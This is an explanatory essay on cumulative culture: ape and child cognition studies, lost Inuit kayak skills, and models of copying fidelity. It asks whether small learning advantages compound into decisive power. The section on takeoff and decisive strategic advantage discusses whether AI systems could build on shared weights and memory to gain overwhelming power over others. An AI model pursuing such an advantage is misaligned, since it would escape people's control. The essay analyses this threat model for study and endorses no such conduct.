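# Whether small cognitive advantages compound into decisive power through cumulative culture

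## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Cumulative culture is the growth of knowledge and skills over generations, each of which learns from the last and adds to what it learned, until no individual could reinvent the result. Many anthropologists think it is the main reason humans, rather than another intelligent ape, came to dominate the planet. They argue that human ancestors needed only a modest advantage in learning from one another, because most of humanity's later power came from the knowledge that accumulated over thousands of generations. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar argument. AI systems can copy and pool what they learn, so a small advantage could perhaps grow into overwhelming power in the same way, but sooner.

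### Humans and chimpanzees

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) compared whole genomes and dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The human brain tripled in size within the last few million years and is now 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's, according to *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016).

That is a big anatomical change, but it is small compared with the difference in how the two species live. *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), the chimpanzee's entry in the Red List of threatened species, gives a range of about 2.6 million square kilometres in 21 African countries. Its estimates for the four subspecies add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 animals, and the number is falling. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projection of 8.2 billion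 people for July 2026, or roughly 20,000 for every chimpanzee.

People also live almost everywhere. According to Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's *The cultural niche* (2011), humans spread out of Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000. No other land vertebrate has so wide a range, and local genetic change played only a small part in the expansion. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich contrasts humans with ants, which also cover much of the globe but did so by splitting into some 14,000 species, whereas humans spread as one species with many different toolkits.

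The total weight of a group of animals is a crude measure of its control over the environment. In the 1850s, all wild mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, whose researchers led the study, puts today's wild mammals at 60 million tonnes. Human biology has barely changed since the 1850s, so brain size can't explain the gap that has opened since then.

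### Five claims

The route from this comparison to a conclusion about AI has several steps, and it is easy to run them together. Taken apart, they are:

1. The cognitive difference that first set human ancestors apart from other apes was small.
2. That difference let knowledge accumulate from one generation to the next.
3. Accumulation turned the small difference into a large gap in capability, meaning in what humans could do.
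4. The gap in capability gave those who had it control over others: humans over other species, and some human societies over their neighbours.
5. AI systems could repeat steps 2 to 4, starting from a small advantage of their own.

Someone can accept the list up to any point without accepting the rest. For example, a society might build up great skill and never rule anyone. AI might also develop quite differently from humans, even if humans owe everything to accumulated knowledge.

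The word "first" in claim 1 matters because a living human differs from a living chimpanzee by the starting difference plus everything that has happened since, much of which may be a product of culture. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that brains grew because there was more and more worth learning. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and better hunting, knowledge of where to find roots and honey, and cooking supplied the extra calories. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, places the start of the process well over a million years ago and attributes it to a shift in ecological conditions rather than a special mutation for language or reason. If that is right, the tripling of brain size is largely a result of accumulation, and we can infer little from it about the original advantage. If brains grew first, for some other reason, then the starting advantage may have been large,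 and the human case would no longer be an example of a small difference that compounded.

A simulation that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe complicates even Henrich's side of the argument. In it, a species is more likely to enter the runaway process if its ancestors were already good at learning alone, since somebody has to discover the first knowledge worth copying. So a small difference may have been enough only for a species that already had considerable ability.

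### The vocabulary, with a kayak

Boyd and colleagues describe how the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost the kayak. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the group's older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fish spears but could not make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, while their numbers fell. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew again.

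*Social learning* is learning from other individuals or from what they leave behind, rather than finding something out alone. A boy who watches his uncle build a kayak learns socially, and so does one who studies an old kayak on the beach. After the epidemic killed the people who could build kayaks and the kayaks were buried with the dead, only individual invention was left, and it did not bring the kayak back in forty years.

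The keel, a later addition to the kayak, shows more clearly how such a tool comes into being. When firearms reached West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to break. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they made their rudders badly and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to hold a kayak steady enough to shoot from. Fifty years of small improvements then produced the modern keel.

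This is a small example of *cumulative culture*. It shows the *ratchet effect*, in which people keep improvements, so later learners start from them instead of from scratch. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, which lets a wheel turn forward but not back. A boy who learned to build kayaks in West Greenland in the 1870s didn't have to repeat Reimer's failures. The Polar Inuit, however, had lost improvements that earlier generations had made.

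*Transmission fidelity* is the share of a skill or body of knowledge that survives each handover from one learner to the next. Small differences in fidelity compound. If 90 percent of a skill survives each handover, about 35 percent is left after ten handovers, compared with about 90 percent if 99 percent survives each time. Knowledge grows only where people add improvements faster than they lose old ones. But high fidelity may matter less for simple objects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments in which people improved simple tools over successive generations without copying how their predecessors had made them, because they could work out the method from the finished object. Copying errors also sometimes lead to improvements, as they did with the keel.

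Muthukrishna and Henrich use the term *collective brain* for a connected population regarded as the unit that stores knowledge and innovates. In the 1820s the Polar Inuit as a group came to know less, although none of them became less intelligent. Muthukrishna and Henrich list three main sources of innovation, all of which are present in the keel example. These are luck (the hidden plates), recombination (a ship's rudder on a kayak) and gradual improvement. They expect innovation to speed up with the size and connectedness of a population, with transmission fidelity, and with variety in what people know and do. More connection is not always better, however, and *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) gives the electric car as a warning example. Electric cars made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but nearly vanished after the Model T arrived, because everyone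 had moved to one design before the alternative had time to improve.

An *open-ended* process of accumulation has no fixed ceiling. A keel's design can only be improved up to a point, and if all human culture had been like that, people would have perfected a few tools and stopped. Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that open-endedness is what distinguishes human culture, because other animals accumulate too. A young leafcutter ant queen starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and over millions of years of this the fungus has become genetically distinct from its wild relatives. Humpback whale songs grow more complex over time. But animal traditions eventually stop developing. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Thomas Morgan guesses that this is because other animals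 may struggle to imagine long sequences with goals inside goals. Even making his sons' breakfast requires this, because he has to fetch the pots, measure the ingredients, cook and stir, and serve, and each step has its own steps inside it.

If Morgan and Feldman are right, claim 2 needs rewording, because the important change was the removal of a ceiling, and the mental ability behind it may not have been small. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of cumulative culture, which researchers have never settled. The animal cases usually lack the sustained growth in complexity that people associate with human cumulative culture.

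### Where the idea came from

Bernard Mandeville wrote in 1714 that human achievements owe more to time and many hands than to individual genius. Much later, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985, published formal mathematical models of how cultural traits spread and change, much as population geneticists model genes. In 1993 the psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues gave the name "cumulative culture" to what chimpanzees seemed to lack. The ratchet image also comes from Tomasello's work. Laboratory experiments with chains of learners began around 2008. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) brought the case together for general readers.

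The main rival explanation is that people are cleverer than other animals. John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker hold that humans evolved an "improvisational intelligence" that lets them reason out solutions to new problems on the spot. They accept that people also learn from each other, which in their view spreads the effort each discovery takes. Boyd and colleagues concede that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success.

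Their best-known evidence is the fate of lost explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and everyone on the expedition died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived. The comparison is good evidence that intelligence without local knowledge fails, at least over a couple of years. It can't show how much intelligence it took to build up that knowledge, because Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain.

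Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body could not otherwise get from the maize, and so prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. Henrich reports that when interviewers asked about the ash, people called it their custom and thought it unnecessary. A population can evidently hold useful knowledge that none of its members can explain. This counts against the view that somebody must first have worked it out, though somebody may have done so and the reason was later forgotten.

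### Takeoff, decisive power and AI systems

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe its length and abruptness. *Decisive power*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, is the ability of one group to get its way against all others combined. Even the richest and best armed country lacks it if the others could stop that country by acting together. The speed of a takeoff matters because it determines how much a head start is worth. A developer three months ahead might be far beyond its rivals for a while if the takeoff lasted six months, but three months would hardly count if it lasted twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and others have long disagreed about what the human case implies for takeoff speed.

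The AI systems in question are mostly *language models*, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model's *weights* are the many numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with access to the file containing them can copy them exactly. An *agent* is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor or web browser. Several agents may have a *shared memory*, a store of notes, code or results that all of them can read and add to.

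Copying a model's weights transmits what it has learned perfectly, which no human teacher has ever managed. But an exact copy contains nothing new. For a ratchet, some system also has to find an improvement, and the next system has to start with it. It helps to have a *verifier*, meaning a test, score or proof checker that shows whether a proposed improvement is real. The Greenland hunters could easily test their kayak by seeing whether it kept its course while they aimed.

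### What kind of evidence bears on each claim

Psychologists can partly test whether the original difference was small by comparing apes and young children on the same tasks. But they can't test the ancestors themselves, and a child who has learned to talk has already had years of culture.

Mathematical models can show that a small difference in learning could, under stated assumptions, be enough to start cultural accumulation and produce a large gap. Laboratory experiments can test some of those assumptions with groups of real people over hours or days. The evidence for what actually happened, and how long it took, is archaeological. It concerns when tools became too complex for one person to reinvent and whether they stayed that way.

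Whether knowledge gives one group control over others has to be judged from history, where numbers of people, disease, geography and political organisation may also explain who prevailed. Statistics on population and economic growth test the narrower claim that knowledge has compounded, with each advance making the next come sooner.

The claim about AI needs its own evidence, however strong the human case turns out to be. Experiments with groups of AI agents can show whether they build on one another's work or merely repeat it. The record of AI laboratories and the market is relevant to whether a developer with a small lead can widen it when rivals can learn from what it does.

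## Tests that compare human and animal minds

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the best-known comparison of apes and young children on the same problems. They wanted to decide between two ideas. If a bigger brain makes humans better at everything, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis instead holds that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use those skills to learn the others. If so, at some age before school has had much influence, children should be no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already well ahead at tasks involving people.

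The test battery has 16 tasks and took each subject three to five hours, spread over several days. Ten tasks concern the physical world. For example, the experimenter hides a reward under one of three cups and swaps the cups around, or shakes a cup so that the food inside rattles, and the subject has to pick the right one. The other six concern people. The subject has to copy a demonstrated way of getting a reward, follow someone's gaze, or work out from a failed attempt which cup a person was trying to open. The subjects were 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year.

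Children and chimpanzees both got 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children scored 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They suggested that a two-year-old's physical cognition is still roughly at the level of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees some six million years ago.

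The pattern is less clear than the averages suggest. The chimpanzees matched the children's physical score largely because of one task, with a single trial, in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward. About three quarters of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with under a quarter of the children. Without that task, the children would lead by about 73 percent to 67. The social gap depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials and which the children passed 86 percent of the time and the chimpanzees 10 percent. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to about 20, which is still a clear lead, and the children won five of the six social tasks. But they also beat both ape species on the three causal tasks that required judgement rather than tool use. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may therefore be specialised in understanding hidden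 causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

### Monkeys, ravens and the test itself

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports how 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons did on the same tasks. Monkeys have smaller brains than apes, even relative to body size, and the two lineages split at least 24 million years ago. The table combines these results with those of Herrmann and colleagues. "Theory of mind" means the ability to work out what others see, want or know.

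| Percent correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Macaques | Baboons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 | 54 | 69 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 | 67 | 66 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 | 46 | 46 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 69 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 | 59 | 57 |

The chimpanzees beat the macaques on space and causality, and the baboons on causality alone. Most of the difference in causality came from the stick task, which no monkey solved. The macaques beat both ape species on theory of mind, mainly because they kept looking up whenever the experimenter did, which may be little more than a reflex.

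These results may mean that brain size matters less than most people suppose, but the battery may also be poor at telling animals apart. Schmitt and colleagues point out that much of it comes from developmental psychology, where researchers used it to trace human skills. The social tasks may be too hard for any monkey or ape, and the physical tasks may be too easy.

Studies of birds add to the doubt. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for eight ravens and tested them four times between the ages of four and 16 months. The ravens did about as well as the apes on everything except the spatial tasks, and already did so at four months. But when another team gave the battery to four species of parrot, which have a reputation for cleverness, the parrots performed no better than chance. The ravens' testers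 had raised them by hand, whereas the parrots' testers had not, and Pika and colleagues suspect that this affected the results. They also cite a reanalysis of the original chimpanzee and child scores, which found a distinct spatial ability but no division between social and physical ones. That reanalysis leaves the children's lead in copying intact but weakens the claim that the lead comes from a separate set of social abilities.

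If a bird's relationship with its tester can affect its score, an ape's might too. The children in the original study had a tester of their own species and a parent in the room, while the apes had a tester of another species. Boesch (2007), in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, objects more broadly that most claims of human uniqueness come from comparing captive chimpanzees with white middle-class Westerners, and that neither group is typical of its species. The primatologist Frans de Waal has raised similar objections. A commentary, *Away from ethnocentrism and anthropocentrism* (2010), goes furthest, arguing that captive animals live in such different conditions that they cannot represent wild ones at all.

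Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who both worked on the original study, defend it in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*. They reply that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. Herrmann and colleagues had also measured how readily each subject approached strange people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict anyone's social score, so fear of the tester probably doesn't explain the gap. It is harder to rule out that the apes cared less about what a human was pointing at, or saw less reason to copy one.

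The subjects' ages also matter, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were about two and a half. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because writing and arithmetic had not yet changed how they think, but we can infer little about adults from a tie at that age. Pika and colleagues cite work showing that these skills develop faster in children than in chimpanzees or bonobos, so children may simply match chimpanzees at two and a half and surpass them later.

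### A puzzle box in three stages

Herrmann and colleagues tested their subjects one at a time. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave a puzzle box to whole groups to see whether their members would build on one another's discoveries. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial then let it slide to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

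Fifteen of the 35 children reached the third stage of the box in only two and a half hours. Of the 33 chimpanzees, one reached the third stage in 30 hours and four more reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours, and only two reached the second. Dean and colleagues also trained one female from each of four other chimpanzee groups to open all three stages and then returned them to their groups, but their example made little difference.

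The children helped each other. On 23 occasions one child told another what to do, and 215 times a child gave away a sticker it had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin gave food to another. Only the children mostly repeated the actions they had just seen. Every child who reached the third stage had benefited from teaching, copying or gifts, whereas seven of the eight who made no progress had benefited from none of them. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on this combination of social behaviours. They found no support for several other explanations, such as theft of rewards, dominant animals monopolising the box, or satisfaction with a method that already works.

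In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, experimenters taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a token out of a box, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a better one. Only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that could watch a companion who knew the better method switched. Chimpanzees can evidently replace a habit with a better method, but they may need a stronger reason than people do.

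Victoria Horner, a primatologist quoted in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, questioned the rewards, asking whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets.

A more serious problem was that nobody had checked whether a child could open the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, including Dean, gave the same box to 35 children, one at a time, for 20 minutes each. Some reached the third stage alone. The box therefore tests cumulative culture only in a weak sense, in which skills improve step by step as learners build on each other. It doesn't meet the stricter requirement that the result lie beyond what any individual could invent. We also don't know how much of the children's advantage over the chimpanzees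 came from their helpfulness, since children may just be better at puzzle boxes.

### More capacity instead of a special skill

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, think that children are better than animals at nearly everything because of a general increase in information capacity. They define this capacity as the amount of information that a mind can store, and move between its parts, in a given time. They criticize other researchers for proposing "silver bullets", single abilities such as grammar, imitation or reading other minds that supposedly made humans unique.

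Their theory makes three predictions. Other animals should have some success even at tasks people consider uniquely human. Humans should do better than other animals on simple tests of learning and memory, including ones with no social content. And a modest increase in capacity should be able to produce new kinds of abilities.

The most telling example offered for the prediction of partial success is a bonobo that learned language alongside a human child. Both started at three months old, with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. Yet the bonobo could tell a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water, which takes some grasp of grammar. It struggled with long requests, such as one to give two different foods to someone. This looks more like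 a limit on how much it could hold in mind than a missing faculty for grammar. But a theory that stresses special social skills can also allow apes some success, so this prediction does little to distinguish the rival theories.

The learning and memory results are better evidence. In one task, the subject sees three objects and has to learn that the odd one out hides the reward. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and chimpanzees needed 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. People can learn more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. In one kind of memory test, monkeys forget about three times as fast as humans, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys. Chimpanzees come closest to human performance in a task where numerals flash on a screen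 and the subject has to touch their positions in order. With five numerals, well-practised chimpanzees performed within the human range. With six, they scored 65 percent, compared with 80 percent for people.

A special talent for inferring what others think probably wouldn't help anyone find the odd wooden block. But these comparisons reflect upbringing as well as inborn capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves attribute the children's speed partly to instruction, and four-year-olds can also say "the different one" to themselves. Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" find such problems easier too.

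Cantlon and Piantadosi offer a biological mechanism. Across species, the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, predicts how well animals resist an impulse or judge quantities. Genes largely fix that number before birth, and human fetuses produce cortical neurons for longer than other primate fetuses do. Pika and colleagues put the number of neurons in the whole human brain at 86 billion, more than in any other primate. The human prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning and self-control, now seems to be mostly an enlarged version of a chimpanzee's, though scientists once thought it was different in kind. If so, the human mind could have evolved fairly easily, through an increase in what apes already had.

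The animal scores fit this mechanism less well than Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest. They explain the success of ravens and crows by the density of neurons in their brains, which is similar to that of primates. But a raven's brain is a small fraction of the size of an ape's, so at a similar density it has far fewer neurons. Monkeys also matched apes on most of the battery despite their smaller brains. Either neuron numbers matter less than the theory requires, or the battery isn't sensitive enough to detect the difference. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that information capacity is difficult to measure directly.

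Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that more memory can produce new kinds of ability. Nobody can tell that ABAB repeats a pattern after hearing only AB or ABA. A learner that can hold only three items in mind will therefore never discover the rule, however clever it is otherwise, and can only memorise. Using a computer model of pattern learning, they found that there were generally no rules worth finding until memory could hold more than four or five items. An analogy, such as dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar, also requires holding four items in mind. A little extra memory around this point could make whole classes of rules learnable at once, including rules about tools, grammar and other people.

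They also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, the simplest kind, which need only a fixed number of memory states. With more memory, it can recognise some others. The threshold is very low, since log(log *n*) is only about five for an input of a billion symbols (using logarithms to base 2). But the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer, and a brain doesn't grow when it hears a longer sentence. The theorem is therefore an analogy for what happened in human evolution, and the argument from ABAB is stronger.

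They conclude that "differences in degree yield differences in kind," and they interpret the puzzle-box results the same way. Most chimpanzees couldn't take in three stages in a row. Learning by watching is especially demanding, because the learner can't choose the pace or ask for a repeat. Even apes that get plenty of direct social contact don't reach the level of a human child.

Cantlon and Piantadosi put the growth in human capacity at a doubling, which then "snowballed" as culture and learning reinforced each other over millions of years. A doubling is small compared with the difference between a termite probe and a power station. But the children learned the odd-one-out rule about ten times as fast as the chimpanzees, which is more than a slight advantage. The pair's theory is compatible with cumulative culture as the main source of human power, but it makes it less likely that the process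 started from a knack for copying alone.

### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn from each other

Two experiments published on 6 March 2024 challenged the common view that other animals learn from their companions only what each could have discovered alone. In the best-known version of this view, the "zone of latent solutions", a chimpanzee watching another use a tool notices the tool and the place, then works out the technique for itself. On this view, only humans copy the technique.

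van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a kind of vending machine. The animal had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer go back, and the machine then released peanuts. In three months no chimpanzee did this, although about 75 balls lay nearby and both groups were keen enough to break the lid off once. The team then trained one female in each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch. Within two months 14 more chimpanzees had learned the trick.

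All 14 learners had watched at least nine successes first, and the order in which they learned matched who had watched whom. But one female, Renate, saw 406 successes and never got a peanut. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the learners copied the technique or picked up simpler cues about what to use and where. The result may depend on the task. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* describes four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary that failed to learn stone toolmaking from human demonstrations.

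Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, but no bee opened a box. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators, and five learned to open the box within about 13 hours of shared foraging.

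Both results weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not find out alone. They also suggest that invention is at least as much of an obstacle as copying, since people had to supply the invention in each case. Bridges and colleagues needed two days to train a demonstrator, and had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab because the bees otherwise ignored it. Without such help in nature, a species may be able to pass on a two-step skill but never have one to pass on. This fits Henrich and Muthukrishna's finding that animals already good at learning alone are more likely to enter the runaway process. Neither experiment went as far as an improved method, which would be the next step in cumulative culture.

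Wild chimpanzees may have built on earlier techniques a few times. After more than 30 years of field studies, Boesch argued that their techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and digging out termites look like local additions to a shared stock of older methods. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* treats these as minimal cases compared with human culture, and notes that researchers have inferred the sequence of additions but have not observed it.

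Morgan and Feldman base their view that human culture is uniquely open-ended on a comparison with animal traditions, epigenetic inheritance (the passing on of chemical marks that affect how genes work) and the direct effects of parents on their young. They found both accumulation and faithful copying outside human culture, so they considered seven other possible explanations, including the inheritance of acquired traits, the variety of people one can learn from, and purposeful innovation. They settled on scope, the range of variations a system can pass on. For example, a bumblebee tradition of pushing two tabs can go no further, but a person who learns to make a hinge can put it on a door, a box or a pair of scissors.

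But even if many species accumulate a little culture, a large difference in how fast or how faithfully they do it could matter, for reasons that mathematical models make precise. And if open-ended accumulation depends on holding long, nested sequences in mind, as Morgan has suggested, the extra capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe may make it possible.

### From living animals to their ancestors

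All of this evidence comes from animals alive today, while the first step away from the other apes happened sometime in the last six million years. The comparisons are most useful for ruling out candidates for that step. If humans and chimpanzees share an ability, their common ancestor probably had it too. Chimpanzees can learn from each other, so learning from others can't alone have been what was new. Bumblebees, which are much more distant relatives, show that a tiny brain is enough for some learning that looks surprisingly advanced.

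A difference between living species is much harder to date. Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans have, and they may have lost skills that the common ancestor had. Herrmann and colleagues turned to fossils and concluded that the crucial social skills came after *Homo erectus*, a human relative of one to two million years ago. Its brain grew during childhood in a pattern closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, and there are few signs that its groups differed much in culture. Henrich, however, places the start of cumulative culture well over a million years ago. If both are right, cumulative culture began before the social skills that supposedly made it possible.

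The order of cause and effect is uncertain for the same reason. Dean and colleagues assume that these abilities work today much as they did in our ancestors, and they treat teaching, copying and generosity as the abilities that make accumulation possible. But teaching is most useful when there is something difficult to teach. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses whether teaching came before cumulative culture or grew out of it, and a test on children who already teach can't show which came first.

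The cultural intelligence hypothesis implies that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but no one could ethically test this. And if brains and culture drove each other's growth, today's gap between human and animal minds is at best an upper limit on the original gap. A tenfold advantage in learning a simple rule today could have started out much smaller.

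## Mathematical models of how small learning differences grow

If the gap between human and animal minds was once much smaller, something must have enlarged it. The simplest candidate is the arithmetic of copying. Suppose someone who can make a fish trap teaches one learner, who later teaches one more, and so on. Each learner either acquires the whole skill, with probability *p*, or fails and ends the chain. The second person has the skill with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and the average number of people who ever have it is

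1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

That comes to 10 people if *p* is 0.90, 20 if it is 0.95 and 100 if it is 0.99. The blog post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses the step from 90 to 95 percent to argue that culture may become abruptly more useful as a species makes fewer copying errors. That step halves the failure rate, which doubles the life of the skill. A species that copies badly gains much less from a five-point improvement, since going from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens the chain only from 2 people to 2.2.

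But every such chain eventually ends unless copying is perfect, as Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) argue in *One cultural parent makes no culture*. Skills last because several people learn from each person who has them. With *n* learners each, every holder of a skill produces *np* new holders on average. The skill can spread if *np* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, so the threshold is *p* = 1/*n*.

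In a large population of constant size, a skill stops spreading when learners start to meet people who would teach them what they already know. Suppose each learner watches two people and has a chance *p* of picking up the skill from each one who has it. The share of the population with the skill then settles at (2*p* − 1)/*p*², or at zero if *p* is below one half. The skill disappears when *p* is 0.48, but about 15 percent of people keep it when *p* is 0.52, so a difference of four percentage points can decide whether a tradition exists. At 0.60, about 56 percent keep it. Even above the threshold, a new skill can die out because it starts with a single inventor, whose pupils may happen not to learn it. With two learners per teacher and *p* at 0.60, 44 percent of new skills die out.

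### From one skill to many

For culture to accumulate, a group must build on its skills as well as keep them. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a group's whole stock of skills and practices, which they call traits. The group can invent up to ten basic traits from scratch and starts with two. At each step it invents a basic trait, combines two traits into a new one, modifies a trait or loses one. A new trait is usually a little better or worse than the one it came from, and the group tends to lose its less useful traits first. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and Lewis and Laland tested many different probabilities for the four events.

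When losses made up more than half of all events, the group was sometimes left with no culture. At 50 percent, a little culture accumulated. At 40 percent, the group had far more traits, and they were more complex and more useful. The loss rate by itself explained 75 percent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30 percent for combination and about 10 percent for modification. These figures overlap because the four probabilities must add up to one. The rate of invention from scratch made no significant difference.

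The threshold at one half follows largely from the model's design, because each event adds or removes one trait and the number of traits can grow only while additions outnumber losses. A related objection is that a lower loss rate in this model automatically means more creativity. Lewis and Laland addressed it by running further simulations in which the four rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most, although modification now mattered more than combination.

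Loss rates are hard to translate into copying fidelity. Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity instead of simulating copying, because Enquist and colleagues had found that a trait's lifespan grows exponentially with fidelity. They also note that nobody had measured the fidelity of different kinds of social learning in any species. Their model shows that a modest improvement in copying could push a species over a threshold, but we don't know how close to one our ancestors were.

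Better copying also takes time. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (Nakata and Takezawa, 2023) describes a simulation in which agents look for routes through a network where the most distant goals bring the largest rewards. Each generation divides a fixed number of rounds between following its teacher's route and exploring. After a single run along the shortest route to a goal five steps away, under 6 percent of students reached it on their next attempt. Generations that spent more rounds on lessons went further when the task was too hard for anyone to master alone in the time available, but exploring worked better when the task was easier. Accumulation was also less likely if teachers always demonstrated the route they rated best than if they varied it a little.

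Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, similarly argue that exact copying suits an unchanging environment, and that copying with some trial and error may preserve a skill better in a variable one. So the benefit of accurate copying depends on what there is to pass on. Our ancestors' first skills were presumably simple, so better copying would have helped them less than it helps a modern apprentice.

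### Learning from the best

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, added the number of learners as a factor to explain how Tasmanians could have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In this model, *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than this teacher. The most common result is a distance *a* below the teacher's skill, and *b* measures how widely the results spread. A few learners surpass the teacher through luck or a useful mistake, as the young Greenland hunters did when they hid their rudders under water.

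Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The best of *N* results from such a curve lies, on average, *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the commonest one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rest is addition. The commonest result is *a* below the old best, and the new best is *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the commonest result. From one generation to the next, the average skill therefore changes by

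−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

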